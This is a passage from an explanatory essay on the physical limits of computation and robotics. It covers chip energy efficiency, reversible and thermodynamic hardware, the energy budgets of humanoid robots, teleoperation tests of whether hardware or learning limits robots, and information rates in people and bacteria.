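The gap is far larger when only a model's final output is counted. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses 1.8 joules to produce one token, a piece of a word, and assigns each token 12 bits. That energy is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer minimum for 12 bits. But producing a token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, so most of this gap comes from the amount of calculation rather than from inefficient transistors. A better algorithm could narrow the gap on the same chip.

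### The "semantic constant"

Li, whose argument for discrete symbols appeared at the start, proposes that heat also limits how complex a single mental step can be. The limit, which Li calls the semantic constant, is

B ≈ power × time/(kT ln 2)

An agent can supposedly move from one meaningful state to the next only if the rule for that move has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most B bits. For a 100-watt computer and a 10-millisecond step, B is about 3.5 × 10²⁰.

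No robot comes near the limit that heat sets on the complexity of a step. A program that predicts the next state has to fit in the robot's memory, and the T5000's 128 gigabytes hold about 10¹² bits. The limit set by memory is therefore about 300 million times lower than the one set by heat.

The formula is also poorly justified. The paper's abstract describes the limit as proved, but the main text introduces it as a postulate. Landauer's principle concerns the number of bits a computer erases, while Kolmogorov complexity concerns the length of a program. A very short program can run for years and erase any number of bits, and a long one can finish after erasing very few.

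Li uses the constant to explain why people find some AI decisions incomprehensible, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. On this account, a machine with a higher B can take in at one step what a human brain, at about 20 watts, cannot. But the same formula allows a 20-watt brain nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits for a one-second thought, so the heat limit does not explain why the experts failed to understand the move.

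### The ultimate limits

Quantum mechanics and relativity set other limits on any computer of a given mass and size. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated them for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of 1 kilogram and a volume of 1 litre.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value for 1 kilogram in 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound | Information in a region of given size and energy | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits |
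| Lloyd's memory limit | Information that matter and radiation can store in that volume | About 10³¹ bits |
| Bremermann's limit | Speed of processing for a given mass | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second |
| Margolus–Levitin theorem | Speed of moving between distinguishable states with a given energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second |

Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann's derivation for misreading the uncertainty principle. The sounder Margolus–Levitin theorem shows that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Dividing the energy among many parallel processors does not raise the total number of operations, because each processor becomes slower.

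The Jetson AGX Thor developer kit takes up about 1.6 litres and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 10¹² bits. Lloyd's laptop would be about 10³⁵ times faster and have about 10¹⁹ times as much memory.

Engineers can ignore these limits because a computer could reach them only by using its entire mass as energy for computing. By Lloyd's formulas, the laptop's contents would reach nearly 600 million degrees. In a real computer, almost all the energy is in the mass of its atoms and unavailable for computing, and each bit involves a huge number of electrons. Even a millionth of a joule would allow 6 × 10²⁷ operations per second under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but a chip would melt long before it reached that speed.

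### What does limit a chip

Nearly all chips use CMOS, which represents bits as electric charge on transistors and wires. Ho and colleagues collected typical energies for the main steps, and the last column compares them with the Landauer limit.

| Step | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 50 million |
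| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² joules | 1.7 billion |

Moving a bit often takes more energy than calculating with it. Charging and discharging a wire wastes CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. Shrinking transistors reduces the energy they need, but a wire's capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads for some 15 years.

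Halving the voltage cuts the energy used in switching to a quarter. But transistors leak current even when they are off, and they switch more slowly at low voltages, so they leak for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage to become the main use of power. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, prevented that by cutting leakage by orders of magnitude.

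Memory traffic is a particular problem for robots. The T5000 can read 273 gigabytes a second, or about 550 billion 4-bit parameters. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have to perform about 1,900 operations with each parameter it reads. A model that writes its output one symbol at a time performs only about two per parameter for each symbol, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. Processing an image is more efficient because the model applies the same parameters to many patches at once.

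In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA introduced the Jetson T3000, a module with roughly half the size and power of the T5000. Its advertised peak of 865 trillion 4-bit operations per second is less than half the T5000's, but it reads memory at the same 273 gigabytes a second. According to 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, the T3000 runs language models and vision-language-action models about as fast as the T5000. If so, memory speed also limits how fast the T5000 runs these models.

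Heat removal is the other constraint. The H100, a data-centre processor that NVIDIA released in 2022, produces 700 watts on a chip of about 8 square centimetres, more than ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Data centres can pump liquid past such chips, but a humanoid has to get rid of its computer's heat through its own body. Engineers can set the T5000's power between 40 and 130 watts, so a robot with poor cooling can run it more slowly.

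### How much better ordinary chips can become

Ho and colleagues estimated the greatest efficiency CMOS could reach by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires. They chose a range of values that future engineers might achieve for each input, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply voltage, and drew many random combinations from these ranges.

The middle estimate for the maximum efficiency of a conventional chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. Wires use more of the energy than transistors. The estimate is a forecast, not a proven limit, and it excludes reversible logic, optical links and processors that calculate inside their memory. Even at this efficiency, each operation would use about 74,000 times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit.

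To compare the forecast with chips that use 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, chips could become up to 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

| Chip | Operations per joule | Improvement left under the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² (16-bit) | 207-fold |
| Meta's MTIA | 2.1 × 10¹² (16-bit) | 140-fold |
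| Jetson T5000 | 8.0 × 10¹² (4-bit) | 590-fold |
| Rubin, with its share of a data centre | 1.4 × 10¹³ (4-bit) | 340-fold |

The figure for MTIA comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips, its current data-centre processors, in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip. That power also runs cooling, networking and other processors, so the chip alone is more efficient than the table shows.

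No chip has come close to contradicting the forecast, but a few years of progress is a weak test of a limit hundreds of times beyond current chips. The new chips cast doubt on the assumption about precision, since Rubin performs only about 9 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, not the 16 times assumed. Rubin could therefore improve about 180-fold before reaching the limit for 16-bit numbers, compared with about 340-fold for 4-bit numbers.

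Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. At those rates, a chip like Rubin would reach the middle estimate in 15 to 23 years. Progress may slow sooner, because some past gains came from using less precise numbers, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

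### Reversible and thermodynamic chips in 2026

An ordinary chip wastes the energy stored on a wire each time it discharges the wire. A reversible chip charges the wire gradually, then recovers the energy for the next step. If a wire with resistance R and capacitance C takes a time t to charge to voltage V, and t is much longer than RC, the loss is about CV² × RC/t. Taking ten times as long therefore wastes a tenth as much energy.

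The London company Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River, that recycles energy using a power supply on the chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares this power supply to a pendulum, and ordinary logic to hammer blows. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If that is the ratio of an ordinary circuit's energy use to Ice River's, Ice River uses 29% less energy, close to the 30% saving reported in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

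Vaire kept the chip's logic simple, and told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that it aims to make a second chip that competes with ordinary ones on power, speed and size. According to FirstPrinciples, theoretical estimates suggest the gain could be up to 4,000-fold, and the company plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. A 30% saving is less than ordinary chips gain in two years at recent rates, so reversible computing has not yet been shown to be worthwhile in practice.

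Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise as part of the calculation instead of spending energy to suppress it. This suits tasks that need random samples, such as generating images.

- **Normal Computing** has produced a design ready for manufacture, CN101, and Normal Computing is aiming for up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency on selected tasks. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from a British research funding agency, already shows the chip.
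- **Extropic** has shipped a desktop system built around its X0 prototype to early users. Extropic's *Summer 2026 Announcement* (2026) describes gains of several orders of magnitude over graphics processors, but for "a Z1-like chip", not for the X0.

In Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, Extropic's founder puts the practical gain from thermodynamic computing at about 100-fold for niche uses. Many robot policies turn random noise into actions, and thermodynamic hardware could supply that noise efficiently. But most of the policies' computing consists of multiplying by billions of stored parameters, which a more efficient source of noise doesn't reduce.

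### Is the brain already near the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and controls a body far more skilfully than any robot's computer does. Robots' computers will need at least that much power to match the brain if it is close to the best that physics allows, but they could eventually need much less if it is wasteful.

Jacob Cannell argued for the first view in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong. He estimated that a reliable bit takes roughly 1 electronvolt, or about 40 kT. He compared a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, to a device that multiplies approximate quantities, and multiplying to a useful precision takes many times that energy. He also treated a wire as a row of tiny cells that each use energy to pass on a bit, which gives about 1 electronvolt per nanometre. He concluded from these estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of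 the best possible irreversible computer.

Critics, including the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), replied that these energies are specific to particular devices and not required by the laws of thermodynamics. As described earlier, a careful design can recover the energy that keeps a bit reliable.

Cannell's figure for wires is not a physical limit. With today's capacitance and 0.7 volts, CV² comes to 0.6 electronvolts per nanometre, close to his number. But in the most optimistic case that Ho and colleagues consider, with a tenth of the capacitance and 0.1 volts, CV² is almost 500 times lower. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link already sends data through 100 metres of copper using a few watts, or less than 10⁻⁹ joules per bit, while Cannell's figure implies 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Such cables are much too thick to wire up a brain, so his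 figure may still be a fair rule of thumb for tightly packed wires.

It is harder to say how much computing a synapse does. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each handles 1 to 10 signals a second, each signal uses between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. John von Neumann's estimate from the 1950s, which Litowitz and colleagues cite, was 10⁻¹⁰ joules per operation of a whole nerve cell. Divided among several thousand synapses, that gives a similar figure. The T5000 uses 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 4-bit operation, so if one operation can replace one synaptic signal, it already roughly matches the brain's efficiency. A CMOS chip at the middle forecast would then be about 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than the brain. If replacing a signal takes hundreds of operations, that advantage shrinks or disappears, and Cannell's conclusion becomes much more plausible.

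The brain has a clear advantage in memory. Its synapses store information where they use it, whereas the T5000 has to fetch its parameters from memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at 4 bits each would take 50 terabytes, about 400 times the T5000's memory capacity, and the T5000 would need three minutes to read that much data once.

The dispute matters less for robots than it may seem, because a human brain controls a body on 20 watts and a robot can use five times as much. If Cannell is right, a robot's computer could not become much more energy-efficient than a brain, but the robot could still use more power, or send hard problems to a data centre when it can tolerate the delay.

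### Where a humanoid's energy goes

Manufacturers publish a robot's battery capacity and running time, and dividing the first by the second gives its average power. The table does this for two humanoids announced in 2025, the Figure 03 and 1X's lighter NEO. Each is then assumed to carry a T5000 running at 40 to 130 watts.

| | Figure 03 | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 2.3 kilowatt-hours | 0.84 kilowatt-hours |
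| Stated running time | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Average power | 460 watts | 210 watts |
| Computer's share | 9–28% | 19–62% |
| Running time if computing took no energy | 5.5–7.0 hours | 4.9–10.5 hours |

The computer's share of a robot's power use is uncertain, because the processor rarely runs at full power all the time. Tesla reported that its 2022 Optimus prototype used about 100 watts sitting still and 500 watts walking briskly, so movement accounted for about 400 of the 500 watts.

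Little of the motors' energy goes into useful work. Lifting a 20-kilogram box by a metre takes 196 joules, so a robot that lifts one every ten seconds does about 20 watts of work. The rest of the energy heats its motors and gears, or goes into holding up its own arms and keeping its balance. Springs, lighter limbs and better gears could save much of this, and no law of physics sets a minimum close to 400 watts.

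Battery capacity is the main energy limit on today's humanoids. An eight-hour shift at 460 watts takes 3.7 kilowatt-hours, 60% more than the Figure 03's battery holds. Lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the extra cells would add almost 6 kilograms for the motors to move. Swapping or recharging the battery during the shift avoids the extra weight, and an arm bolted to a factory floor can use mains power.

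The motors use most of the battery's energy in a heavy robot that walks and lifts. In a light robot that spends much of its time standing still and computing, the computer can use as much energy as the motors or more, so a more efficient chip would let the robot run noticeably longer on each charge.

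## Is it hardware or learning that holds today's robots back?

A bigger battery would let a humanoid fold shirts for longer, but not better. To fold them better, the robot may need better cameras, hands and motors, or only a better policy for its current hardware. Researchers can test this with teleoperation, in which a person operates the robot by remote control. If the operator sees only what the robot's sensors show, the operator is in effect another policy for the same robot. The best possible policy must then score at least as well as the operator, so if the operator succeeds at a task that the robot's own policy fails, the sensors and motors didn't cause the failure.

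### People and policies on the same robot

Several 2026 studies report both scores. *TEAR* (2026) tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. *HumDex* (2026) and *Teleopit* (2026) give figures for humanoids, and *π0.7* gives them for the industrial arms that folded shirts without folding data collected on those arms.

| Study | Task | Success with a person in control | Success with a policy in control |
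|---|---|---|---|
| *TEAR* | Picking up and placing objects | 100% | 50% |
| *HumDex* | Average over several humanoid tasks | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| *Teleopit* | Putting a bottle in a box | 96% | 90% and 95% (two policies) |
| *π0.7* | Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms | 80.6% | 80% |

The first row is the most informative, because the arm was clearly capable of much more than its policy achieved. *TEAR* also describes a system that switches control between the policy and a remote operator. The arm succeeded in 90% of attempts with the operator in control 27% of the time, which suggests that the policy was good enough for most of the task but not all of it.

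The tie in the shirt test doesn't show that the arms had reached their limit, because the operators might have improved with practice. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with remote-controlled robots, but they had never folded shirts with these arms, and each had only three attempts and no warm-up.

Success rates can also hide a large difference in speed. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four policies with human operators on one robot arm, which moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operators averaged 10.5 seconds per item. The two best policies averaged about 77 seconds, and the worst 166. An item that the robot lost for good counted as 240 seconds, so part of the sevenfold gap comes from failures rather than slow movement. The best policies moved about half of the items within 30 seconds but fell far behind on the difficult ones. All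 four had trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations with standard settings, so more careful training might have narrowed the gap.

If the operator fails too, the robot's hardware may still not be to blame, because the remote control may be poor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, studied tasks such as turning a cylinder within a robot hand. When software copied the operator's finger positions, the hand succeeded in 7% of attempts. It succeeded in 80% when the operator indicated where the fingertips and the object should go and a learned controller computed how to push. The motors were the same in both cases, so the result shows that they were good enough. It doesn't show that the hand's own sensors were, because an external motion-capture system supplied the object's position to the controller.

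### What the operator knows

The test is fair only if the operator has no more information than the robot, but many operators have more. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a robot that sorted identical-looking objects weighing 50 and 350 grams. The operators who demonstrated the task knew each object's weight in advance, and for some other tasks they used side views that the policy never received.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) shows how this can mislead a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot had to pick up a block that started outside its camera's view, using whichever hand was better placed. In one set of demonstrations, the operator could see the block directly and reached for it at once. In another, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand. Policies trained on the two sets performed very differently.

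If the block is equally likely to be on the left or the right, choosing the correct hand requires 1 bit of information, and the robot's camera supplies none of it until the robot leans over. Any policy that reaches before leaning over will therefore choose correctly only half the time. A direct comparison with the operator would suggest that the policy was weak, but it fails because it lacks the operator's view. A policy that leans over to look before reaching could get that information without an extra camera.

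Restricting the operator's view can produce a better policy. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), operators who saw only the robot's own camera images sometimes chose worse movements than operators with a full view. But policies trained on demonstrations from operators with the restricted view did substantially better, because those demonstrations relied only on information the policies also received.

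Operators also bring a lifetime of experience with cups, cloth and cables, but this does not undermine the test in the same way as knowing where today's block is hidden. The robot has to get the block's location from its own sensors, whereas knowledge of how cloth usually folds is part of a policy that it could in principle learn without new hardware.

A human operator's score can understate what a robot's hardware is capable of. *SAPS* (2026) tested ways of blending a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model. With the same real robot, thirteen operators succeeded significantly more often using the blend than by remote control alone, and the blend also beat the model alone.

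### Practice on the same robot

When a policy improves without any change to the robot, that is further evidence that the hardware was capable of more. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model from Physical Intelligence learned from its own attempts on a two-armed robot with three cameras. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, and its predictions were used to label each action as good or bad. The policy was trained on all the actions with their labels, then run with the label set to "good".

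Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. Some of that gain came from the human corrections, but two rounds of practice without them still raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

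In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) concentrated practice on the hardest few seconds of a task. They kept the large model fixed and trained a small network to adjust its actions. The success rate for driving in a screw 3 millimetres wide rose from 20% to 65%. Each of the four tasks took between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting time spent resetting the equipment. A person still had to judge each attempt, decide when the small network should take over and sometimes intervene.

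The same method made the robot faster than the people who taught it. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median time to plug in an Ethernet cable was 4.6 seconds for the original policy, 2.9 for expert operators and 1.3 for the practised policy, converted from control steps at 50 a second. Half of the practised policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught on the edge of the socket, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no operator had demonstrated.

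These gains also carried over to a general model. *π0.7* was trained partly on data that the specialised π∗0.6 models collected while practising. It matched their success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster.

A policy can fit one machine too closely, though. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy that inserted a pipe with 93.3% success on one arm succeeded in only one of ten trials on a second arm of the same model. Small differences in calibration and setup probably caused the drop. Engineers could build more uniform arms or train policies that adapt to each arm, so this kind of failure isn't clearly a problem of either hardware or learning.

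### Where better hardware helped

In some tasks, a sensor was missing. *LessMimic* (2026) describes a humanoid that had to sit down on a chair behind it. With only a front camera, its vision policy failed every time. Adding a rear view raised the average success rate to 31%. The task may still have been possible with only the front camera, since people can sit down by looking at the chair first and then feeling for it. A policy with a good memory might do the same, and a touch sensor on the robot's back would help it find the seat.

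More cameras help some tasks more than others. *Pixel* (2026) tested a mobile robot on three tasks, with all three of its cameras and with only the two on its wrists. For policies trained on teleoperated robot data, average progress through the tasks fell only from 78.7% to 74.0% without the third camera. Progress fell from 82.9% to 58.6% on one task but rose slightly on the other two. The small rises may be due to chance, because each task had 20 trials and results varied widely between trials.

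Touch is a stronger candidate for a missing sense, because camera images show so little about force. *The Missing Touch* (2026) showed operators where and how an object was pressing on the robot's fingers as they rolled a peg. The researchers then trained one policy on demonstrations with this feedback and another on demonstrations without it. The policy trained with feedback needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the other needed 19. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, but the first policy was also significantly faster and moved more consistently. The touch sensors helped at least partly by letting the operators give better demonstrations.

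A robot can also get some information about force from the sensors it already has. The policy that sorted objects by weight in *Mind the Gap* had no force sensors, touch sensors or motor-current measurements. It compared the commanded position of the arm with the position the arm reached, since a heavier object makes the arm lag further behind. This lag is enough to tell 50 grams from 350, but it gives much less information about where a fingertip touches an object or whether the object is starting to slip.

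### Cameras or lidar for driverless cars

Majumdar and colleagues asked how low the collision rate can go with cameras alone. That question is still open for real streets, so the evidence has to come from driving.

Human drivers have no lidar, so eyesight, with some help from hearing and the feel of the car, provides enough information to drive at least as safely as people do. Many crashes involve drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a driver who was always alert could do better with the same eyes. But a car's cameras may cope worse than eyes with glare or darkness, and if a pedestrian on an unlit road hardly changes the image, no software can recover the missing information. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. The closest equivalent of the teleoperation test would be to have a person drive the car using only its camera images.

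Waymo's cars, which combine lidar with cameras, radar, detailed maps and Waymo's own software, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This record shows that the combination works, but not how much lidar contributes. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's would not show this either, because the companies' cars also differ in software and in where they drive.

A fair experiment would use one type of car on the same streets, with two versions of the software, each trained for its own set of sensors. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive about 35 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that removing lidar doubled the rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 2.5 billion miles per version. A large fleet could complete the first test within months, but if cameras alone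 were much worse, the test would cause extra injuries. Replaying recorded drives with the lidar data removed would be safer, but it would not show what would have happened after the car acted differently.

### How many bits do people use?

People handle objects far better than robots do, and by one estimate they need little information to do it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They calculated this by counting the possible actions a person chooses between in a given time, allowing for how predictable each choice is.

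A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first have to memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements the cube is in, which takes 65 bits to specify. The fastest memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye take in more than a billion bits per second, about 100 million times the typist's rate.

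The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that this estimate leaves out the unconscious processing that controls the body. The typist's 10 bits specify which keys to press, but not how to move each finger or hold up the arms.

The data-rate theorem supports this objection. A standing person balances roughly like a 1-metre pole, which needs at least 4.5 bits per second to avoid falling forwards or backwards and about as much again to avoid falling sideways. Staying upright therefore takes nearly 10 bits per second, in addition to any information used for typing. Standing still takes more, because precision requires extra information. The estimate of 10 bits per second is more convincing as a measure of deliberate choices than of everything the brain does.

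The figure of about 10 bits' worth of deliberate choices per second is a measurement of what skilled people achieve, not a proved ceiling. Still, their senses take in far more than that, much as the balancing robot's camera produced millions of times more bits than its task required. If the figure is right, a robot with ordinary cameras is more likely to lack the ability to pick out the right bits than to lack bits.

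### Bacteria and the robots that resemble them

The bacterium *E. coli* is in the opposite position. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. It tumbles less often when food gets more concentrated, so on average it drifts towards the food.

Mattingly and colleagues (2021), in *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited*, measured how much information the cell's sensing system obtains and how fast the cell climbs towards food. In weak gradients, a cell gets about 0.01 bits per second, far less than the 1 bit it would need to know whether it is heading the right way. They also derived the highest climbing speed that this information allows, and found that real cells reach at least half that speed. Making perfect use of the information would therefore at most double a cell's speed, and any further gain would require better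 sensing.

So little information can be useful because the cell doesn't have to be right every time. Leighton and colleagues analyse a swimmer whose heading drifts at random in two dimensions. When information is scarce, their bound implies that

average speed towards food ≤ swimming speed × √(0.35 R/D)

where R is the information rate in bits per second and D measures how fast the heading drifts. With R at 0.01 and a typical D of 0.06, the swimmer can make progress at up to 24% of its swimming speed. Doubling that would take four times as much information.

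*E. coli*'s swimming and tumbling falls well short of this second bound, which covers every way of steering. To reach it, a bacterium would have to sense which side the food is on and turn smoothly towards it, but bacteria typically sense only whether conditions are improving. Its body, as well as its sensors, therefore slows it down.

The smallest robots are the most like *E. coli*. In 2025, engineers at the Universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described light-powered swimming robots about 0.3 millimetres long, each with a simple processor, a tiny memory and a temperature sensor accurate to about a third of a degree. Suppose such a robot has to find the warmest part of a dish in which the temperature rises by 1 degree per centimetre. The difference across its body is 0.03 degrees, which its sensor can't detect. It has to remember one reading and swim about 3 millimetres, ten times its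 own length, before the temperature has changed by as much as the sensor's error.

A better policy could help this robot only a little, for example by averaging more readings as it swims. Engineers can get much more out of a microrobot by moving the sensing and computing outside its body. Many experimental microrobots have no sensors, and a computer tracks them through a microscope and steers them with magnets. The microscope's resolution and the computer's delay then limit the robot. A household robot already carries cameras and a computer with plenty of capacity to spare, and the results from teleoperation and practice suggest that it does not yet fully use them on many tasks.
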